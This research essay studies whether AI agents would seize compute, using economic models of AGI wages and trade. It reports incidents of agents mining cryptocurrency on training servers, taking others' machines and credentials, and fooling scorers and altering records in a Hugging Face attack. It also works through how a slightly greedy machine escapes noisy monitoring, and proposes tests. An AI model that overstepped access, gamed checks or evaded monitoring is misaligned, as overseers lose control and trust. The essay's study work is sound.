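Most people pay for compute, food and housing out of their wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages once computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defines it as having a way to do every kind of work with a finite, though possibly expensive, amount of compute.

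For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the hours people work, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute it takes to replace an hour of human work. Restrepo assumes that α settles at a finite value for every kind of work and that the total amount of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as energy production probably does. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality. He proves that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the rest of the economy would grow until a shortage of that work limited further growth, and assigning compute to it would then be worthwhile. People alone may continue to do some supplementary work.

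Suppose replacing an hour of a technician's work takes 5 accelerator-hours. Employing the technician for an hour then frees 5 accelerator-hours for other uses. At $2 each, those hours are worth $10, so in the long run an employer pays the technician about $10 an hour. If the technician asks for more, the employer uses accelerators instead. If the employer offers less, a rival who wants to save compute offers more.

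| Price of an accelerator-hour | Accelerator-hours to replace an hour of work | Long-run wage | Hours of work to rent 100 accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5 | $10 | 20 |
| $6.00 | 5 | $30 | 20 |
| $0.20 | 5 | $1 | 20 |
| $2.00 | 1 | $2 | 100 |

The technician's wage rises and falls with the price of compute. In the first three rows, an hour of work always buys 5 accelerator-hours, so a higher price doesn't stop the technician from renting compute. A better algorithm does more harm than a higher price, because if the program needs only one accelerator-hour to do an hour of the technician's work, that hour of work buys only one accelerator-hour.

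Restrepo's model has no agents that want compute for themselves, but we can add the proof-searcher's demand. If the proof-searcher bids the price up from $2 to $4, the hospital's bill and the technician's wage both double. The higher price hurts people who need compute but have no labor to sell, such as the hospital's patients.

The wage can't rise above the cost of the compute that could do the same work, even for work that computers never take over. Restrepo shows that such work stays human only because people do it for less. If hotel staff asked for more than the compute would cost, the hotel would save money by automating their work.

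Meanwhile, labor's share of income tends to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 workers and each can replace 5 accelerators, or 5,000 in total. If the economy also has 5,000 accelerators, workers receive half of all income. If it has 495,000, they receive 1%, although each still earns $10 an hour. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can now perform about 10^21 operations per second, up from 10^15 in 1980, and cites an estimate that the long-run total could reach 10^54. He puts a human brain at up to about 10^18, so even billions of brains would add very little to the long-run total.

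This share matters for anything in fixed supply. A constant wage buys at least as many machine-made goods as before, but if the price of land rises with total income, it buys less and less land.

Restrepo is more optimistic about workers' total earnings. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce everything as they did before and earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them can't raise total output, so what they give up by leaving must be worth at least as much as their old wages. Workers as a group therefore earn no less than before AGI, though some may earn less.

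The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. People in the zone also need fields and electricity, for which they would have to compete with the AGI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this but answers that AGI would help increase the supply of such resources. He adds that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and similar resources would rise, and people own those resources. This reply is sound for landowners, but it doesn't protect tenants who have only a wage, and in Korinek's model people may not own the land forever.

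### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, first object that compute can't replace all work. Spectators watch athletes because the athletes are human, so a machine that ran faster wouldn't do the same job. They think this objection barely weakens the model, because the economy could still grow without limit if computers did enough of the other work. Doing work that compute can't replace may let a few people earn more than the compute limit allows, but most technicians don't do such work.

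Their second objection matters more for the question of who gets compute. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labor doubles output. If production also needs rare earth minerals, which nobody can make by working harder, their supply may limit growth even with AGI. Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. The model also leaves out how people change what they buy as they grow richer, for example by spending more on health care.

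Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers will benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose as it moves to full automation. When machines have taken over the tasks that need the most expertise, wages have tended to fall. The owners of AI could also become so politically powerful that workers would no longer receive what their work is worth. This weakens Restrepo's reassurance about total wages, because an employer that doesn't have to compete for workers could pay less than a competitive wage of $10.

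Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips, which AI developers use, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown. For language models, they had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, and more efficient hardware had the effect of another 45-fold increase. If progress in both algorithms and hardware slows down, twice as much computing power will cost about twice as much.

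If compute grows more slowly, machines will take longer to undercut the technician, which could help people's wages. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that for some tasks it would stay cheaper to employ people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But slower growth would also worsen the hospital's shortage of compute, because the hospital and the agent would have fewer accelerators to share.

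### What comparative advantage guarantees

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, from the newsletter Noahpinion, gives a hopeful view of human work because people seem to have found new tasks faster than machines took over the old ones. Economists also find hope in comparative advantage, which gives an agent short of compute a reason to hire people as technicians.

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from a trade, but the gain is relative to not trading and may be tiny. Suppose the technician needs $8 for every hour worked to pay for food and housing. A wage of $10 is enough to live on. When the price of compute falls to $0.20 and the wage to $1, the technician still gains by working rather than earning nothing, but can't live on the wage.

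The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the same comparison to horses as Soares to argue that no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay more than some minimum. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers this a real possibility, although wages have risen through two centuries of automation.

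Restrepo corrects the usual textbook account of trade, in which each country specializes in what it does relatively best. In Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize. If the other is large enough, it produces both goods, and its costs set both prices. AI would be the large country here, so people might not have any kind of work to themselves, and a person's wage would depend on what the same work costs the AI.

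*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people and machines may not trade at all. It assumes that a fixed amount of money circulates and that each participant keeps to one pattern of spending. Suppose people get 1 unit of benefit per dollar spent on their own products and b units per dollar spent on an AI's products, and the AI spends all its money on people's products. If people buy only from the AI, each side ends up with half the money, so people get b/2 units for each dollar in circulation. If people buy only from themselves, they end up with all the money and get 1 unit for each dollar in circulation. They therefore buy from the AI only if b is at least 2.

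With more participants, Cai and colleagues find cases in which far more capable agents sell nothing to weaker ones. In their model, a dollar always buys the same benefit from a given seller, so the AI can't attract customers by cutting its prices, as it probably would in a real market. Their point that money may not come back still applies to the agent in the facility, which spends what it earns on accelerators. People get that money back only if they own the chips, the sites or the power plants.

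### When buyers can't tell machines apart

So far we have assumed that buyers know what they are buying. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what happens when buyers can't see exactly how a machine divides its work.

In their economy, machines and electricity produce output, which can become either new machines or goods for people. The amount of electricity is fixed, and people decide how much each machine gets. They can't change a machine's software, which the machine copies onto every machine it builds. The software contains a number h. The machine uses its first h units of output to build copies of itself and turns the rest into goods for people.

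The best machine for people has an h of 1. Each machine lasts for one round of production, so this one makes a single copy to replace itself and uses everything else for people. A machine with an h of 1.01 makes slightly more than one copy. A copying error could produce such a machine, and the model doesn't include any desire to spread.

If buyers can read h, machines with an h above 1 have a price of zero in the equilibrium that Ely and Szentes construct. A firm that owns one can't make money from extra copies, so it doesn't supply enough electricity for the machine to make them. As a result, the greedy machines never outgrow the others, and production stays efficient.

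If buyers know nothing about h, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Those with an h of 1.01 multiply faster and displace the others. As the number of machines grows, each gets a smaller share of the electricity, until it can only just build its own replacement and nothing is left for people. Electricity then costs nothing, since nobody can profit from using it.

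Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic, in which buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. The signal equals the true number plus an error between −a and a. A machine that makes one copy never produces a signal above 1 + a, so a higher signal exposes a greedy one. Suppose people treat an exposed machine as harshly as possible and destroy all its copies. The growth factor of a machine with an h above 1 is then

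h × (chance that its signal stays at or below 1 + a)

For example, suppose a is 0.1 and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line to zero as its size rises to a. People then catch a machine with an h of 1.05 about 12.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and it dies out. They catch a machine with an h of 1.01 only 0.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads.

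Ely and Szentes prove that however precise the signal is, some machine takes enough for itself to spread but too little to be caught. People get nothing in the only stable outcome.

The theorem doesn't cover how fast this happens. In the example, the machines with an h of 1.01 double their share about every 140 generations. If the monitoring is ten times as precise, even the fastest-growing greedy machines need about 14,000 generations to double their share. People who noticed that they were getting less from their machines would have time to act if a generation lasted years, but little time if the machines were software that copied itself within minutes.

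The result also requires that small excesses almost always go undetected. If people caught a machine with an h of 1.01 more than 1% of the time, it would die out. Ely and Szentes assume smooth errors, meaning the chance of being caught shrinks faster than the excess does. If people instead read the software of one machine in fifty and destroyed the copies of any machine with an h above 1, they would catch any excess 2% of the time, however small, and machines with excesses below 2% would die out. The model rules out such audits by assuming that nobody can read the software reliably.

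The danger for the facility is an agent that does good paid work but diverts a little compute to its own search. Customers choose agents by price and quality, and a 1% diversion is hard to detect from either. If operators copied whichever agents expanded most, the share of diverted compute could grow even if no single agent took much. So honest markets are not enough to protect people's compute, and customers also need to know what the agents use it for.

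### Who owns what the agents earn

An agent with no property of its own can outbid the hospital only with its owner's money. Restrepo expects almost all income to go to the owners of compute, and those owners could be people. In that case the hospital loses its accelerators to other people, and a government could use taxes to help it. Restrepo mentions paying everyone an income out of the gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a tax on income from land doesn't reduce the supply of land, so in principle the gains could compensate everyone who loses.

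These remedies become harder if agents own what they earn. Korinek (2018) says in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that machines could come to control resources without breaking any rules, either because they own something at the start or because they accumulate wealth faster than people, perhaps by being more productive or more patient.

Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and agents with 10%. People spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while the agents reinvest nearly everything and theirs grows by 10%. After 29 years the two groups are equally rich, and after 60 years people hold 9% of the total. People are then more than three times as rich as at the start, but total wealth has grown 33-fold. If the price of land has risen as much as total wealth, people can afford only a tenth as much land as at the start. *Redistributive Policies for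 the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy like this, in which people and AI both accumulate capital and the human share gradually vanishes even though AI respects people's property.

People who already own land don't have to buy it, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation". People would keep land and other scarce resources that they couldn't sell to AI. The ban is necessary because people would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than the agents, and the agents could offer more than any person would because they would earn more from the land. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, they could receive an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources.

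For the facility, this would mean reserving accelerators, and the power to run them, for the hospital. The hospital couldn't sublet them to the agent, even if the agent offered enough money to build several new wards. That ban would sometimes be wasteful. The reservation would also last only as long as the agents respected the law, as Korinek and Stiglitz point out.

### Why today's demand for compute is not a test

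In 2018, Korinek listed several trends that would fit the rise of artificial agents, including rising prices for programmers' work and Silicon Valley land, and a fall in labor's share of income. These trends also fit ordinary explanations, such as the success of a few technology companies.

Compute prices are ambiguous in the same way. Firms and people pay for today's accelerators because they want the results. Even when an agent uses thousands of accelerator-hours on a task, a customer requested the task and pays for it. The hospital still loses its accelerators if an AI company outbids it, so a shortage of chips or power matters to people whoever causes it. A shortage also shows how quickly suppliers add capacity when prices rise, and so how long people would have to wait for it if agents did bid against them.

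But it doesn't show what an agent would buy for an objective of its own. To test that, researchers would have to give an agent money to spend freely and compare the compute it bought with what its task required.

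## Checking the prediction against current agents

An agent that takes compute doesn't confirm the prediction just by taking it. The argument is about agents that take compute because it helps with something else they value, so a case has to meet three conditions to count as evidence:

1. The agent obtains compute beyond what people assigned to it.
2. It does so because more compute serves its task.
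3. Nobody told it to.

Suppose the operator finds the proof-searcher running on 150 accelerators when it should have 100. Somebody may have set the scheduler's limit wrong, so the agent had good reason to think it was allowed to use all 150. The operator may have asked for a proof "by whatever means", and the agent took the phrase too literally. Or the agent may have learned a habit of requesting more machines. If runs that did so tended to succeed in training, it may now request more even for a calculation that can use only one chip at a time.

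The 50 accelerators are gone in each case, but the fix depends on the cause. A correct limit fixes the scheduler, a better instruction fixes the misunderstanding, and retraining may remove the habit. An agent that seeks compute as a means to other goals would look for a way around each fix whenever more compute would help.

Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers useful evidence about motive, but an agent can leave out its real motive. If an agent stops acquiring compute when more compute no longer helps it, that is stronger evidence about its motive.

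### The mining incident at Alibaba

ROME is an Alibaba agent for programming and other multi-step computer tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the servers used to train ROME. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alarms kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alarm times with the training records and found that they matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted accelerators from training to mining and, in one instance, had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine.

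No prompt instructed the agent to do any of this, so the case meets the third condition. It arguably also meets the first, because the developers had provided the accelerators for training. It's doubtful that it meets the second, because the tasks didn't require mining. Mining uses up compute and brings in money, and the money helps with a task only if the agent can spend it on something the task requires. The developers don't mention any purchase.

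If an accelerator earns $1 an hour from mining and costs $2 an hour to rent, the proof-searcher would lose computing time by mining on its own 100 accelerators. A day of mining would use 2,400 accelerator-hours and earn $2,400, which rents only 1,200 accelerator-hours. Mining would help its search only on accelerators it wasn't already using for that search, such as the hospital's, and only if it could rent others with the proceeds.

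*Let It Flow* calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase mixes up two explanations, because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect doesn't. A learned habit would fit the facts at least as well. Intruders often install mining software on the servers they break into, and a model that has read many accounts of such break-ins could repeat the pattern with no use for the money. The developers don't say how often ROME mined or quote its reasoning while it did, so their account isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

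The developers then prepared training examples in which the agent avoids hidden security problems. If later versions of ROME don't mine, that will show the training worked, but not why the first version mined.

### Cases where agents took something else

Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, describes a case closer to the prediction. When Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 found that its account for using another AI model had run out of credits, it found a free model online and used that instead. The agent did this to complete its task, though nobody had assigned it that computation or instructed it to get it. But the free model was available to the public, so the case shows resourcefulness more than capture. The agent also needed only a working substitute for one service, which is a smaller demand than wanting as much compute as possible.

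The overreach was far more serious in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be looking less for the answers than for information about how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

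Some agents gained control of other people's compute. They ran programs on a machine that a customer had rented from a cloud provider, mainly because it gave them easier access to the internet. Another agent noted in its reasoning that it now had credentials for a cloud computing service and was free to find out what they gave access to. In the large joint projects that METR describes, agents worked to fool the scorer, alter records and replace the programs under test. None of these projects was a search for extra processing power.

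The incident is good evidence that current agents will take things they have no permission to use when those things might help them pass, but weak evidence about whether they would take compute. These agents lacked a solvable task and knowledge of the scorer, and more accelerators would have given them neither. An agent whose task is solvable but slow might take accelerators in the same way, but that is a guess. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so it can't rule out a habit of cheating whenever an agent is stuck.

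METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of AI models, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. The list leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehavior, which makes it more useful for this question than a collection of staged scenarios. METR scores each case by how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it deceived people, and 25 cases involve both.

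The list can't show how common resource capture is. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, companies may not have disclosed others, and the scores don't record what the agent was trying to get. Somebody could sort the 44 cases by what the agent was trying to get, but could count only those described in enough detail to tell whether compute helped.

### What agents could do if they tried

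The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can obtain compute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including obtaining compute independently. In these tests, models were improving at several of these skills, but "only in controlled, simplified environments". The report's RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover 2026 models.

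Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports "fast increases in self-replication capabilities". This isn't evidence that models are trying to spread, because a model that obtains compute in a test of that skill is doing what the testers asked. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't meet the third condition. Such tests are still useful for judging the prediction, because an agent that can't obtain compute can't show whether it would take it.

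METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have protected it well against people trying to shut it down.

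A rogue deployment would by definition run on compute that nobody had granted for it. Wiblin suggests that limits on compute are the main reason an agent might want one, since extra resources could help it finish its task. This applies the instrumental argument sensibly, but it is a prediction about motive and needs testing.

### Agents that pay to keep running

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, come closer to a controlled test. They built 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents that ran on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day to stay in the world, plus 0.08 units each time it called its model. It dropped out when its energy reached zero. Agents could gain energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

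In the 12 main worlds, the average agent called its model about 23 times a day. At that rate, an agent with no income would last about eight days out of a possible 25. Energy was therefore something like a compute allowance, which agents needed for whatever else they did.

The agents could give each other energy but could not steal it. In each of the main worlds they elected one agent. In half of these worlds the winner handed out the puzzles, and in the other half the winner had no power and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Winners with real power gave themselves more of the puzzles than random assignment would have. But the longest stretch that any agent went without a puzzle was 1.5 days shorter on average than under random assignment, so the winners didn't simply shut out the rest.

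Zhang and Shang then compared four worlds in which energy was useless with four matching worlds in which it still mattered. In the worlds where it was useless, balances were still displayed and agents could still transfer energy, but no agent dropped out when its balance reached zero.

| Total over four worlds | Energy needed | Energy useless |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | 41 | 1 |
| Transfers that kept another agent running | 12 | 0 |
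| Promises of access to puzzles | 9 | 36 |
| Votes exchanged for access to puzzles | 2 | 5 |

Agents almost stopped transferring energy once it was useless to them, as an instrumental account predicts. Contrary to that account, they bargained over access to puzzles more than before, even though solving a puzzle now earned only useless energy. Perhaps they valued solving puzzles for its own sake, or had a habit of completing whatever tasks were available. They may also have treated the displayed balance as a score.

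Part of the increase in promises came from agents having more time to make them, since all the agents in the four worlds with useless energy lasted the full 25 days. The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT worlds account for 39 of the 40 missing transfers, and DeepSeek worlds account for all of the additional promises. With only two worlds per model in each group, one unusual world could change the results.

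In another four worlds, Zhang and Shang removed the sentence that told agents to survive. Transfers that kept another agent running hardly changed. This suggests the agents didn't need an explicit instruction to respond to the threat of running out, although the world's rules still made that threat clear.

This experiment doesn't show that agents would seize compute, because seizure was impossible and most of the measured transfers were gifts or loans. Its method is valuable because Zhang and Shang changed only whether energy mattered, which let them separate behavior that depended on energy's usefulness from behavior that didn't.

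### Whether current models have a utility function

The theorems about resources assume an agent with a fixed utility function. Researchers can't find one by inspecting a language model, which calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text from the text so far. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it repeatedly and connecting it to tools. What the agent works towards then depends largely on its prompt, so the same model can look for a proof when given one prompt and plan a trip when given another.

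An agent may still act as if it had a utility function if its choices are consistent enough. To check, researchers could ask the proof-searcher to choose between each pair of three options: 50 accelerators today, 100 accelerators next week, and $5,000. An agent that prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first has circular preferences, like Omohundro's traveler. But an agent that chose at random would avoid a circle 75% of the time, so one consistent set of answers is weak evidence. The choices should also stay the same when the researchers reword the question or reorder the options.

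The agents in the Hugging Face incident give mixed evidence. One of them considered an experiment that would have helped other agents, but gave it up after estimating that the benefit applied in less than 5% of cases and that the risk to its own task might be over 20%. That reasoning is close to the expected-utility calculation in the standard argument. But other agents volunteered to help the group learn by taking part in experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

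An agent that valued only its own score would have no reason to volunteer unless it had already lost its chance of a good one. Some agents had, or believed they had, and recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. But METR also attributes participation in the attack to a general inclination to help "peers", so these agents were not clear examples of indifference to everything except their own output. The agents also ran on more than one model and may have differed in how they weighed their own task against the group's.

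Within a single task, though, a utility function may describe an agent's behaviour fairly well, because the prompt stays the same and some of these agents worked towards one aim for days. The same model may have no stable aim across tasks. If so, it has a reason to take compute that will be useful before the current task ends, but little reason to stockpile it for later tasks.

This limits how well current cases can test the theorems. Theorem 2 of the 2016 model describes the best plan of an agent that knows what every action will do. A current agent that misses an easy chance to take compute is not such an agent, so its behavior doesn't refute the theorem. ROME's cryptocurrency mining wouldn't support the theorem either if it served no purpose.

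The cases are more directly relevant to a looser claim, that a program that pursues a task hard enough will take anything useful it can reach. The Hugging Face incident supports this claim for information and access. For compute, the only support so far is one agent that switched to a free service.

### A test that varies how much compute helps

The facility's operator could test the looser claim by giving an agent the same opportunity to take accelerators in each trial and varying only how much they would help the agent. The test should run in a simulated facility so that it can't affect a real hospital.

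In every version, the agent has 100 accelerators and 30 days to find a proof. It can reach the other 900 with the same amount of effort and the same risk of discovery, and the instructions clearly forbid it to use them. The versions differ in the search:

- **Enough:** the search needs 60,000 accelerator-hours, so the agent's own 100 accelerators finish it in 25 days.
- **Useful:** this is the earlier search that takes 100 days on 100 accelerators and needs 334 to meet the deadline.
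- **Useless:** the search also takes 100 days on 100 accelerators, but the program can't use more than 100 at once.

The comparison between the last two versions matters most. In both, the agent will fail if it uses only its own accelerators, but more accelerators can prevent that failure only in the useful version. Without the useless version, researchers might conclude that an agent broke the rules to get compute, when it actually tends to break rules whenever it is stuck.

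| Explanation | Enough | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental demand for compute | Rarely takes | Often takes | Rarely takes |
| Habit of taking whatever is available | Often takes | Often takes | Often takes |
| Habit of breaking rules when stuck | Rarely takes | Often takes | Often takes |

The table doesn't separate instrumental demand from a misunderstanding, because an agent that thinks it has permission to exceed the limit will also use more accelerators only when they help. The instructions therefore have to state the limit clearly. Researchers can first check that the agent repeats the limit correctly and that the simulated scheduler enforces what they think it does. To rule out an overly literal reading, they can keep phrases such as "at any cost" out of the prompt and test whether the results hold across several neutral wordings.

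Researchers also need to know what the agent believes. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents spent days trying to get around a check of their methods that OpenAI hadn't switched on. If the proof-searcher wrongly believes that extra accelerators would speed up the useless search, taking them is still instrumental. Researchers could let it run a short trial on 50 and 100 accelerators and then ask it how long the search would take on 1,000.

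The number of accelerators an agent takes is also evidence of why it takes them. With a deadline of 50 days instead of 30, the agent needs only 100 more accelerators instead of 234. If each additional accelerator slightly raises the risk of discovery, an agent that wants compute only as a means to finish its task should take fewer when the deadline is later. An agent that takes all 900 under both deadlines probably has another motive or hasn't understood the risk.

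To test whether the agent is indifferent to people, researchers can keep the search the same and vary whether anyone is using the 900 accelerators. In some runs the accelerators are idle, and in others a simulated hospital is using them to analyze urgent scans. The risk of discovery has to be the same in both kinds of run, or the agent might leave the hospital's accelerators alone only because the staff would notice sooner. An indifferent agent would take accelerators equally often in both kinds of run.

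The same design can test outbidding. The agent gets a budget, a fixed price and permission to rent the accelerators, instead of a forbidden route to them. It also needs another use for the money, since otherwise it gives up nothing by renting accelerators that don't help it. Researchers can then see whether it rents more when doing so helps the search, and whether it still does when the hospital would lose its place.

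The test needs many runs because agents don't behave the same way each time. Suppose an agent takes accelerators in 15% of runs where they are useful and 5% of runs where they aren't. With 200 runs of each kind, that difference is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 of each, the ratio is only about 1.1, and a researcher couldn't distinguish the difference from chance.

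A clear difference would show that the model has an instrumental demand for compute in situations like the test. If there were no difference, the model might lack that demand, or it might have recognized the test and behaved better than it would in a real facility. A more capable successor could also see ways to use the accelerators that this model missed.

If an agent seizes no compute in 200 useful runs, its true seizure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An operator running 10,000 such jobs a year could then see up to about 150 seizures.
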